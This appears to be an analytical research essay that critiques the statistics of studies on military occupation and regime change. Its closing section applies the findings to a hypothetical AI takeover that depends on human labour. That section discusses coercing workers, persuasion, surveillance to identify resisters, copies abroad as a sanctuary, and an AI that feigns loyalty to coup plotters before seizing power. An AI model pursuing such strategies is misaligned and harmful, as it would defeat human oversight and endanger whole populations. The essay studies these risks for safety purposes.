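Seven of the 24 occupations succeeded, or 29 percent. With so few cases, luck could have raised or lowered that figure considerably. If every occupation had the same probability of success and none affected another, seven successes would be compatible with a probability anywhere from about 15 to 49 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval).

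But the occupations clearly didn't all have the same chance, since six of the seven successes began between 1943 and 1945.

| Occupations begun | Cases | Successes | Mixed | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–45 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| At any other time | 16 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 6% |
| All | 24 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 29% |

Of the occupations on the list, 75 percent of those from the 1940s succeeded, compared with 6 percent of the rest, so the average of 29 percent describes neither group. A planner could quote either rate for a new occupation, depending on whether they expected it to resemble those of the 1940s.

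The 6 percent is also uncertain because it comes from one success in sixteen cases, the Allied occupation of France after 1815. The confidence interval runs from about 1 to 28 percent. Edelstein rates France's occupation of the Saar, a German coal region, as mixed, because France profited from the coal but the inhabitants voted in 1935 to rejoin Germany. Calling it a success would double the group's rate. Counting all four mixed results as successes would raise the rate for the whole list to 46 percent. Edelstein's later book adds two cases but no successes, which lowers the whole list's rate to 27 percent if mixed results are not counted as successes.

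### What leaving cases out does

Edelstein leaves out Germany's control of wartime France, Japan's control of Southeast Asia and the Soviet Union's hold on Eastern Europe. Marcum rated all of these, so we can see how adding them would affect Edelstein's results.

| Cases counted | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelstein's list | 7 | 24 | 29% |
| With 31 occupations by Germany, Italy and Japan, 1933–45 | 8 | 55 | 15% |
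| With six Soviet occupations in Eastern Europe | 13 | 30 | 43% |
| With both groups | 14 | 61 | 23% |

These figures mix two scholars' ratings, so they are only illustrative. Marcum counts all six Soviet occupations as successes because Moscow had secured its main goals when each one ended. Edelstein judges success by whether the occupier's interests stayed safe long afterward. All six territories now belong to NATO countries, so he might well have called them failures, which would lower the success rate from 43 percent to 23 percent.

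He leaves out the US interventions in the Dominican Republic in 1965, Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Haiti in 1994, partly because the troops didn't stay long. Interventions that achieve their goals within a few months therefore tend to be excluded, which makes it hard to test his claim that successful occupations are usually lengthy. If Grenada and Panama counted as successful occupations, the success rate would be nine in 26, or 35 percent.

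Lists of regime changes have similar gaps. Peceny notes that the American-backed Contra rebels helped push Nicaragua's president, Daniel Ortega, into an election in 1990, which he lost. Nicaragua got the kind of elected government Washington wanted, but Downes and Monten leave the case out because nobody removed Ortega by force. Peceny suspects that adding all such cases would make little difference, since the list would then include failed attempts as well.

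### The same occupations, rated twice

Marcum's overall success rate of 40 percent is only moderately higher than Edelstein's 29 percent because two large differences between their studies partly cancel out.

Twenty of the 24 occupations appear on both Edelstein's and Marcum's lists, if Israel's occupations of the West Bank and Gaza count as one. Of these, Edelstein counts seven as successes (35 percent) and Marcum counts eleven (55 percent). Marcum's four extra successes are the first US occupation of Cuba, British rule in Iraq from 1918 to 1932, the Soviet zone of Austria, and the Saar.

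Marcum is more generous because he judges an occupation on the day it ends and doesn't subtract its costs. He worries that scholars who look further ahead will blame an occupation for events that nobody could have foreseen. As he points out, the return of Prussian troops to France in 1871 doesn't make the occupation that ended in 1818 a failure. Cuba is a harder case for his approach, because American troops returned after only four years and the terms on which they had left contributed to the disorder that brought them back.

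The other 113 occupations in Marcum's data lower his average. Their success rate is 38 percent, largely because they include occupations by the losing sides in both world wars.

### Many cases from one war

Of the 134 occupations Marcum studied, 57 arose from the Second World War. The Allies succeeded in 23 of their 29, and Germany, Italy and Japan in only one of their 28. Someone who knew only which side the occupier was on could have guessed the outcome correctly in 50 of the 57.

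Cases like these contain less information than their number suggests. If *n* cases each have a correlation of *r* with one another, they are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent cases. A correlation of 0 means that the outcomes are unrelated, and 1 means that they always match. If *r* were 0.5 for the 28 occupations by the losing side, they would be worth about two independent cases. Marcum allows for this in his margins of error by grouping occupations by war and country. This keeps him from overstating his precision, but it can't separate the effect of an occupier's policies from the effect of losing the war.

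The same problem affects Edelstein's strongest pattern, that occupations tended to succeed when both sides feared the same outside enemy. He ran no significance test because the standard one is unreliable with so few cases. An exact test avoids that difficulty by counting every possible arrangement. If the seven successes were distributed at random among the 24 occupations, six or more would be among the seven occupations with a shared threat only about once in 2,900 tries.

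All seven occupations with a shared threat began between 1943 and 1945. The only other occupation that began in those years was that of the Soviet zone of Austria. If the six successes among these eight occupations were distributed at random, there would be a one-in-four chance that all six had a shared threat. The comparison within that period depends entirely on the Soviet zone of Austria, which Edelstein calls a failure and Marcum calls a success.

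### How occupiers choose their targets

States don't pick countries to occupy at random. In 1814, after defeating Napoleon, the Allies restored Louis XVIII to the French throne and left the country unoccupied. Napoleon came back the next year, and Louis fled. After beating Napoleon again, the Allies occupied northern France because they doubted Louis's government would keep its promises.

Marcum thinks states impose occupations mainly where they expect the defeated side not to comply. If so, occupied countries will give more trouble than unoccupied ones even when occupation helps. But great powers also commit more to places they value. Edelstein observes that occupations have failed most often in regions of doubtful strategic importance, where the occupier soon grows impatient. The choice of targets could therefore make occupation look more or less effective than it is, and it isn't clear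 which effect is larger.

Researchers often estimate which countries states choose to occupy, then adjust their results for that choice. Marcum decided this wouldn't work with his data, because a strategy such as dictating to local politicians exists only where there is an occupation. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes could compare successful regime changes with failed attempts. A similar test for occupations would need a list of countries that states seriously considered occupying but didn't.

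### When the effect comes before the supposed cause

An occupation may last a long time because it is failing. The British kept deciding that Egypt was too unstable to leave. Evelyn Baring, who ran Egypt for Britain from 1883 to 1907, wrote in 1890 that many people arrived with "evacuation on the brain" but that all those he had known changed their minds. In Haiti, the United States stayed partly to protect American investments, which grew more important to the Haitian economy as the occupation went on.

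Edelstein's dates show how an occupation's length can predict failure without causing it. Of the nine occupations that ended within about seven years, five succeeded. Of the fifteen that lasted longer, two did. Someone who knows only that an occupation has lasted more than seven years could reasonably lower their estimate of its chance of success from 29 percent, the rate for all 24 cases, to 13 percent. But this doesn't mean that Britain would have succeeded in Egypt if it had left after seven years, in 1889.

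The three conditions that Edelstein uses to explain success (a need for help, a shared threat and a believable promise to leave) raise the same difficulty, because they are, in his words, "both the causes and the effects" of success. He criticizes the historian John Dower on similar grounds. Dower argued that the occupation of Japan went smoothly because the Japanese and their neighbors considered it legitimate. Edelstein replies that people come to see an occupation as legitimate if it keeps them safe and improves their lives.

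Evidence from the first weeks of an occupation can't be influenced by how the occupation ended. American soldiers entering the Rhineland after the First World War expected to be hated but found hardly any hatred, and the occupation still failed. If scholars rated the conditions in every case only from sources written at its start, they would learn how well those conditions predict success.

### Judging cases with hindsight

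Someone who already knows that an occupation failed may look less carefully for signs that people needed it. Many of Edelstein's threat ratings are close calls, and not all of them favor his theory. He counts South Korea as having a shared threat because many of its political leaders agreed with Washington about the danger from communism, although ordinary Koreans were more skeptical. If he had used public opinion instead, every occupation with a shared threat would have been a full success.

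Edelstein lists the occupation of the Philippines as a failure with only an internal threat. By the late 1930s, however, Filipino leaders also feared Japan, which invaded in December 1941. Another scholar could fairly count Japan as a shared threat, which would give that category its first failure.

Hindsight can also bias definitions that depend on intentions. Edelstein includes a case only if the occupier intended to leave. Marcum objects that scholars shouldn't infer a state's intentions from what happened later, and says they still disagree about what France intended in the Rhineland.

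As a precaution, one researcher could describe conditions at the start of each occupation without revealing how it ended, and two others could rate the descriptions separately. How often they disagreed would show how much the ratings depended on judgment.

### When a civil war begins

The claim that imposed regime change leads to civil war depends on how scholars count civil wars. In the most widely used dataset, an armed conflict needs only 25 battle deaths in a year to qualify, but many researchers reserve the term "civil war" for conflicts with at least 1,000. *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War* (Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl 2019) illustrates the problem with Colombia. The dataset records fighting there from 1964 to 2013, but deaths reached 1,000 in only ten of those years. Those ten years fall into six separate periods, so a researcher could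 count one Colombian civil war or six.

Some datasets count each pair of opponents as a separate conflict. For the second Palestinian uprising, one dataset lists two conflicts in 2000 and five in 2001, although Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl regard them all as one war. At least fifteen major militias were active in Iraq in 2006–07. If each militia's fight with the government counted as a separate war, the 2003 invasion alone could add fifteen civil wars to a study of regime change.

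Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl propose treating civil war as something that happens to a whole country. It begins when armed opponents challenge the government's position as the final authority and ends when that challenge is settled. If the rebels win and the defeated side then takes up arms against them, that counts as a new war.

Many datasets record a single civil war in Afghanistan since 1978, so a study that used them would find that no civil war began after the United States overthrew the Taliban in 2001. Under Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's approach, there were four wars, with new ones starting in 1992, 1996 and 2001. The same invasion would therefore count for or against the theory depending on the dataset.

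Allowing a change of government to mark the start of a new civil war makes sense for Afghanistan, but it creates a problem for studies of regime change. If a foreign power overthrows a government that is already fighting rebels, the data may show a "new" civil war partly because of how one is defined. The fairest tests are countries that had no civil war under way when the foreign power acted, such as Guatemala in 1954.

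Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reran several published studies of civil war with their own data, covering 1945 to 2016, and found that many of the results became weaker or disappeared. Any precise figure for how much regime change raises the risk of civil war is therefore doubtful until someone has checked it against more than one list of wars.

### What local experiments add

Natural experiments avoid several of these problems. In Dell and Querubin's study of Vietnam, a computer's rounding affected which hamlets the air force bombed, so the comparison doesn't depend on how well commanders chose their targets. The study also covers thousands of hamlets instead of a few dozen wars, and officers recorded conditions in them before anyone knew the result.

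But studies that compare places on either side of a cutoff or boundary answer narrower questions. Dell and Querubin's estimates apply to hamlets whose scores were close to a cutoff, and bombing could have had a different effect in places that the Viet Cong held firmly. A boundary that looks arbitrary can also turn out not to be, and it is disputed whether the demarcation line in wartime France was arbitrary.

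Local comparisons can also be misleading when violence moves from one area to another. Suppose two districts each have 50 attacks a month, and a crackdown in one drives some of its insurgents into the other. The first district now has 40 attacks and the second has 60. Comparing them would suggest that the crackdown prevented 20 attacks a month, but the total is still 100. Dell and Querubin looked for this kind of displacement in Vietnam, as Lyall did in Chechnya, and neither study found much sign of it in nearby areas. Insurgents who moved to the other end of the country would be harder to detect.

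Comparisons between districts miss effects that reach every district equally. The torture that broke the insurgents in Algiers in 1957 also turned many people in France against the war. A comparison of Algiers with other Algerian cities might have shown a success, because the loss of support in France weakened the French position equally in all of them.

Results from one war may not apply to another. Shelling reduced attacks in Chechnya and bombing increased them in Vietnam, and both findings are credible for their own time and place. A well-designed study in a third country would be more useful than more data from Chechnya or Vietnam.

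### Which findings hold up best

The table ranks the main findings about conquest, occupation and regime change from the most to the least secure.

| Finding | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|
| States have rarely annexed whole countries since 1945 | The drop is too large for a few disputed cases to reverse |
| Stronger sides fail to win more often than in the nineteenth century | The trend survives leaving out stalemates or late colonial wars, but its cause is uncertain |
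| Bombing hamlets in Vietnam strengthened the Viet Cong | The comparison was close to random, but it covers one war |
| Imposed regime change rarely brings democracy where local conditions are poor | Several studies agree, although efforts to build institutions may help somewhat |
| Installing a new ruler makes civil war and violent overthrow more likely | The direction survives tests for selection, but the size of the effect doesn't have a firm estimate |
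| Insurgents usually win if a foreign state keeps supporting them | The difference is large, but backers may abandon groups that are already losing |
| Most occupations fail | The rate depends heavily on the list of cases and the standard of success |
| Dictating to local politicians works better than other strategies | The estimated effect is large, but one scholar rated both the strategies and the outcomes |
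| A shared outside threat makes an occupation succeed | All seven supporting cases come from one war |
| Longer occupations do better | The dates point the other way, and failing occupations tend to drag on |

The results on regime change rank above those on dictating mainly because Downes compared his cases with failed attempts, while Marcum had no comparable group. Although Edelstein and Marcum both find that most occupations on their lists failed, that claim ranks low because Marcum's success rate rises to 57 percent without the failed occupations by the losing sides in the world wars.

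A claim with a low rank may still be true. Fear of the Soviet Union probably helped the United States in Japan and West Germany. But one new occupation in which both sides feared the same neighbor would provide more evidence about the general effect of a shared threat than another analysis of the occupations that began in 1945.

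## Which findings apply to an AI takeover that needs human compliance

Every conqueror in these datasets was human. Some researchers worry that AI systems could also seize power, by gaining control of governments and other vital institutions in pursuit of goals their developers never intended. Unless robots had already replaced a great many workers, such an AI would still depend on people to build, power and repair its computers. Like an occupier, it would need work from a population that had not chosen it as a ruler.

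### Why an AI would need people

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too, because people run the power plants that supply its electricity. According to The Sociable, a RAND study of extinction risks similarly listed the ability to operate without human maintainers as one of four things an AI would need to threaten humanity's survival.

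Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR wrote in a January 2026 post that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. They might also manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure that would end this dependence.

Human rulers depend on their subjects too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect everywhere as it takes over more work, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

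Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a faster route, in which a small group of people uses AI to take over a state. Soldiers and officials can normally stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. If the plotters could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing. An AI that had only pretended to share the plotters' aims could later take power from them.

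### How long the dependence might last

Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that, together with their robots, factories and power plants, could keep themselves running and multiply even if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra estimates that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

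Their main disagreement is about robots. Lee expects it to take a long time to develop robots that are cheap, durable and easy to repair. He points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread six years ago but are still far from common. Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than hardware does, so better AI could quickly make them useful.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra expects AI companies to train their systems on much of this work because automating it would be profitable. She thinks the systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

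Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates what would happen once AI could do all the cognitive work that people do. He uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. By his calculation, annual robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, while electricity generation would take about four years to double. Factories might need more human workers during the boom. Even on this fast schedule, an AI would depend on people for several years.

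Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are now needed to sustain the world's AI systems, but nobody has made a careful count. For comparison, the US energy sector employed about 8.5 million people in 2024, according to Fortune (2026), though most of their work doesn't go toward powering AI.

### Conquest through local allies

In a 2020 blog post, Daniel Kokotajlo compared an AI takeover with three early sixteenth-century conquests: Hernán Cortés's in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro's in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque's of ports around the Indian Ocean. All three commanded small forces and relied on local allies. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1 percent of his army.

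Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover could likewise be a conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. If that group won, its advisers might become the real rulers and use the people who obeyed them to suppress those who didn't.

The Spaniards also had the usual trouble with puppet rulers. Cortés governed the Aztec capital through its captive emperor until the inhabitants rebelled and drove the Spaniards out. In Peru, Pizarro's puppet, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Spaniards still conquered both empires.

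Readers objected that European diseases explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had seized the emperor and fled, that it also struck his allies, and that Afonso had no help from disease. Disease still mattered a great deal in Peru, where an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived. We also can't infer from three famous successes how often small forces win, but these cases show that a few outsiders can sometimes control millions of people by exploiting local divisions. This fits the evidence from Vichy France that some people will use a foreign ruler against their domestic enemies.

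### Six conditions behind the historical findings

The next table lists conditions that the main historical findings depend on and shows what would happen to each finding under an AI ruler.

| Condition | Historical finding | Under an AI ruler |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler needs local labor | Strikes can make an occupation costly | Holds until machines can do the work |
| The ruler needs legitimacy | Fair and effective government may reduce resistance | Weakens as the need for cooperation falls |
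| The ruler means to leave | Occupations did better when people believed they would end | Partly reverses |
| The ruler's own public is impatient | Strong states often give up long wars | Mostly disappears |
| Troops and informers are scarce | Armies without local information punish the wrong people | Weakens if surveillance is accurate enough |
| Resisters have sanctuary and support abroad | Insurgents with lasting state support usually won | Holds in one country, but not worldwide |

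### What workers could withhold

CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* points out that wiring and cooling a new data center requires electricians, pipefitters and welders, and that a shortage of them already limits how fast AI companies can build. These workers would have some power over an AI ruler that wanted to expand, but less over one that only needed to keep existing computers running, since that takes fewer people.

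A strike can also hurt the strikers. During the occupation of the Ruhr, the German government paid the strikers until it could no longer afford to. Under a worldwide AI ruler, there might be no government to pay strikers, and shutting down the power grid would cut off their own heat and water. A narrower refusal would be easier to sustain. Workers might keep the grid running but refuse to build chip factories, as Norwegian teachers kept teaching but refused to join a Nazi-controlled union.

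Automating most tasks wouldn't necessarily end this leverage. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. But if nothing could be produced without that task, a complete strike by the people doing it would still stop all production.

Workers would lose their leverage if an AI could easily find replacements for them. Cotra describes people with little training who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. The AI would supply the expertise, so almost anyone could take a striker's place. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. Workers whose skills are hard to put into words would keep their leverage longest.

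The number of workers an AI needs also matters. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would have to govern them, with police, wages and officials, and would face many of the problems occupiers have had. One that needed only a few thousand could pay them well or keep them under guard. Cotra thinks coerced people and willing defectors become especially important at that point. Lee doubts the number could fall that low while AI still needed people, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. A mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody in Chile to fix it.

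An AI that had to govern a large population might do so through existing politicians, so Marcum's finding that firm, specific demands worked best could still apply. If the AI could read officials' messages, it would also find it easier to tell who was stalling than Chile did in Peru. But the officials would still have to live among people who might see them as traitors.

### Whether persuasion could replace legitimacy

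Hechter's theory that good government wins acceptance could apply to an AI, since it doesn't require rulers to be elected or native. An AI might run hospitals well and apply the same rules to everyone. But people might refuse to accept a machine as a ruler however well it governed, and we can't estimate how many would from historical cases.

An AI might also try to persuade people to accept its rule. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for British policies in text conversations. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. AI also raised more than three times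 as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

The AI's advantage seemed to come from how much information it could provide. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, written at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims.

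The effects faded, however. Among participants surveyed again, the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A ruler that relied on persuasion would probably have to keep repeating it.

People also have to be willing to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and colleagues (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use in daily life. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this moved support for a specific proposal by only about 1 percentage point, an effect that could have been due to chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

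Forty percent of the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot never encountered the argument because the subject didn't come up, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. An AI that controlled schools, news and entertainment would have many more chances to make its case.

Neither experiment asked anyone to accept a new ruler, and people would probably resist that much more than an argument about basic income. Persuasion could help an AI recruit the minority it needed to run essential services, but the evidence doesn't suggest that persuasion could make most people content with a government that treated them badly.

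### A ruler that would never leave

Edelstein found that occupations succeeded only where people had reason to believe the occupier would leave. An AI that seized power would probably mean to keep it, so it would be closer to a conqueror who annexes a country than to an occupier.

An AI might recruit collaborators more easily if people expected it to rule forever. People who work for an occupier risk punishment once it leaves, as Iglesias found in Peru. They would have less reason to fear this under an AI they expected to stay, and more reason to seek its favor early. Resisters couldn't simply wait for it to leave.

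But an AI would have little way to reassure people about how it would treat them once it no longer needed them. Cortés's allies faced this problem. After the Aztecs' defeat, the Spaniards broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. Engineers who expected similar treatment would have a strong reason not to build the robots that would replace them. One person's refusal would make little difference, though, so each might still take the job. They would need to organize to have much effect.

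Delay tends to hurt a foreign occupier, but it would help an AI that kept adding robots, even if people hated the AI more, because it would need them less every year.

### No public waiting at home

Mack's war-weariness argument would hardly apply to an AI, which would have no voters or soldiers' families to press for withdrawal. It might also have nowhere to withdraw to, particularly if people would shut it down after it lost.

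In this respect, an AI ruling by human compliance would resemble a government fighting rebels in its own country more than a foreign occupier. Such governments have usually won, but their record isn't a good forecast either, because they had human soldiers and local supporters.

Divisions among the rulers could still help a resistance, for example if several AI systems competed for control or the human leaders of an AI-enabled coup quarreled. But Kokotajlo points out that the conquests by Cortés and Pizarro both succeeded, even though Cortés had to fight other Spaniards and Pizarro's men fought a civil war.

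### Whether surveillance could replace informers

In Kalyvas's theory, armies depend on informers, who come forward only where they feel safe. An AI that could identify resisters through cameras, phones and financial records wouldn't need to win over informers or protect them.

Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites research finding that eleven African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes East Germany's network of human watchers as archaic compared with AI surveillance. According to The Insider, language models will help the Chinese authorities spot signs of discontent and suppress protests before they start.

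Others think machines can't fully replace human informers. Small Wars Journal's *Why Human Informants Still Matter in the Age of AI Surveillance* (2026) draws on research about Iran, where the state also learns about people from those around them, such as a colleague who repeats a private joke. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the Journal of Democracy, accepts that AI can make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run but argues that predicting and preventing dissent on a large scale is much harder. It also argues that China has swung between tightening controls and abruptly loosening them.

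Small error rates matter when a ruler monitors everyone. Suppose that 30,000 people in a country of 30 million belong to a resistance movement, and a surveillance system identifies 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 27,000 resisters and about 300,000 other people. If the ruler imprisoned them all, the movement could replace its losses by gaining one recruit for every eleven people wrongly imprisoned. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent, about 3,000 innocent people would go to prison, and the movement would need to gain nine recruits for each of them. Reducing the rate of false accusations from 1 percent to 0.01 percent could therefore determine whether mass imprisonment strengthens the movement or destroys it.

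An AI would also need some way to make arrests. At the planners' rough figure of 20 security personnel per 1,000 people, it would need 160 million personnel to control eight billion people. Fortune reports that about 1.4 million humanoid robots should reach the market by 2035, although Binder's scenario would produce far more. Drones might do some of the work, and the AI would need to control only the places it depended on. Until it had enough machines, it would need human police and soldiers, who could refuse orders or change sides.

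### Where resisters could go

In the RAND data, insurgents rarely won without outside support. If an AI controlled one country, its opponents could get help from other countries, many of which would have good reason to fear the AI. If the AI controlled the whole world, no government would be left to help them. They might hide in remote areas, but they would have trouble getting weapons and replacing their losses.

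An AI could have a sanctuary of its own if it had copies on computers in other countries. People could then regain control of one country without defeating the AI. Governments that wanted to shut it down everywhere would have to cooperate, including with rivals they distrusted.

Foreign support might also lose its value quickly. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, so a two-year lead would mean four times the output. Forethought warns that a coup in the leading AI country could eventually give its leaders control over the rest of the world. Other governments would have the best chance of helping a resistance early on, before the AI had built its own industrial base.

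### The case for setting the comparison aside

Occupiers have failed partly because soldiers get tired, officials pursue their own interests and the right experts are hard to find. No past conqueror could solve these problems by creating a loyal workforce. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as capable as a human expert, if each copy used no more computing power than a human brain. Many of the mechanisms behind the historical findings might not apply to a conqueror that could create a loyal workforce this way.

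An AI might also skip the period of dependence. Cotra thinks very advanced systems could invent tiny machines that build copies of themselves from common materials, which would make robots and most factories unnecessary. Lee doubts that AI could develop such technology quickly. If Cotra is right, though, an AI might need only a few laboratories and some unsuspecting helpers, and studies of how to govern a hostile country would have little relevance.

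The comparison also assumes that people would notice a takeover and decide whether to comply. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future without any invasion, in which companies and governments gradually hand over work to AI because it is cheaper or better. By the time anyone wanted to resist, people might have no essential jobs left to refuse to do.

These objections are strong for a very advanced AI or a gradual loss of control, but weaker for an AI that seized power in the next few years, when robots were still scarce and millions of people ran the systems it needed. In that case, history can at least suggest which kinds of cooperation the AI would need and who could withhold them, though not how well the AI would do.

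### Why 29 or 40 percent isn't the chance of a successful takeover

Edelstein rated 29 percent of occupations as successes, and Marcum rated 40 percent. Both counted only occupiers who had already gained control of territory. An AI would first have to seize power, so neither figure gives the chance that an AI takeover would succeed. If an AI had a 10 percent chance of seizing power and then a 29 percent chance of getting what it wanted, its overall chance would be about 3 percent. The 10 percent is invented, and the history of occupations can't provide a real estimate.

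Some causes of the historical failures also might not apply to an AI. Half of the failures Marcum counts were occupations by countries on the losing side of a world war, but an AI that ruled the whole world would have no outside army to defeat it. Edelstein's list excludes rulers who meant to stay, so it would exclude an AI that intended to rule permanently.

Most importantly, an occupation that failed by Edelstein's standard could still last long enough for an AI's purposes. He requires an occupier's interests to stay safe after it leaves, but an AI that needed human workers only until it could replace them would not need this. Nine of the thirteen occupations he counts as failures lasted about ten years or longer, and Cotra thinks AI will probably become self-sufficient within ten years.
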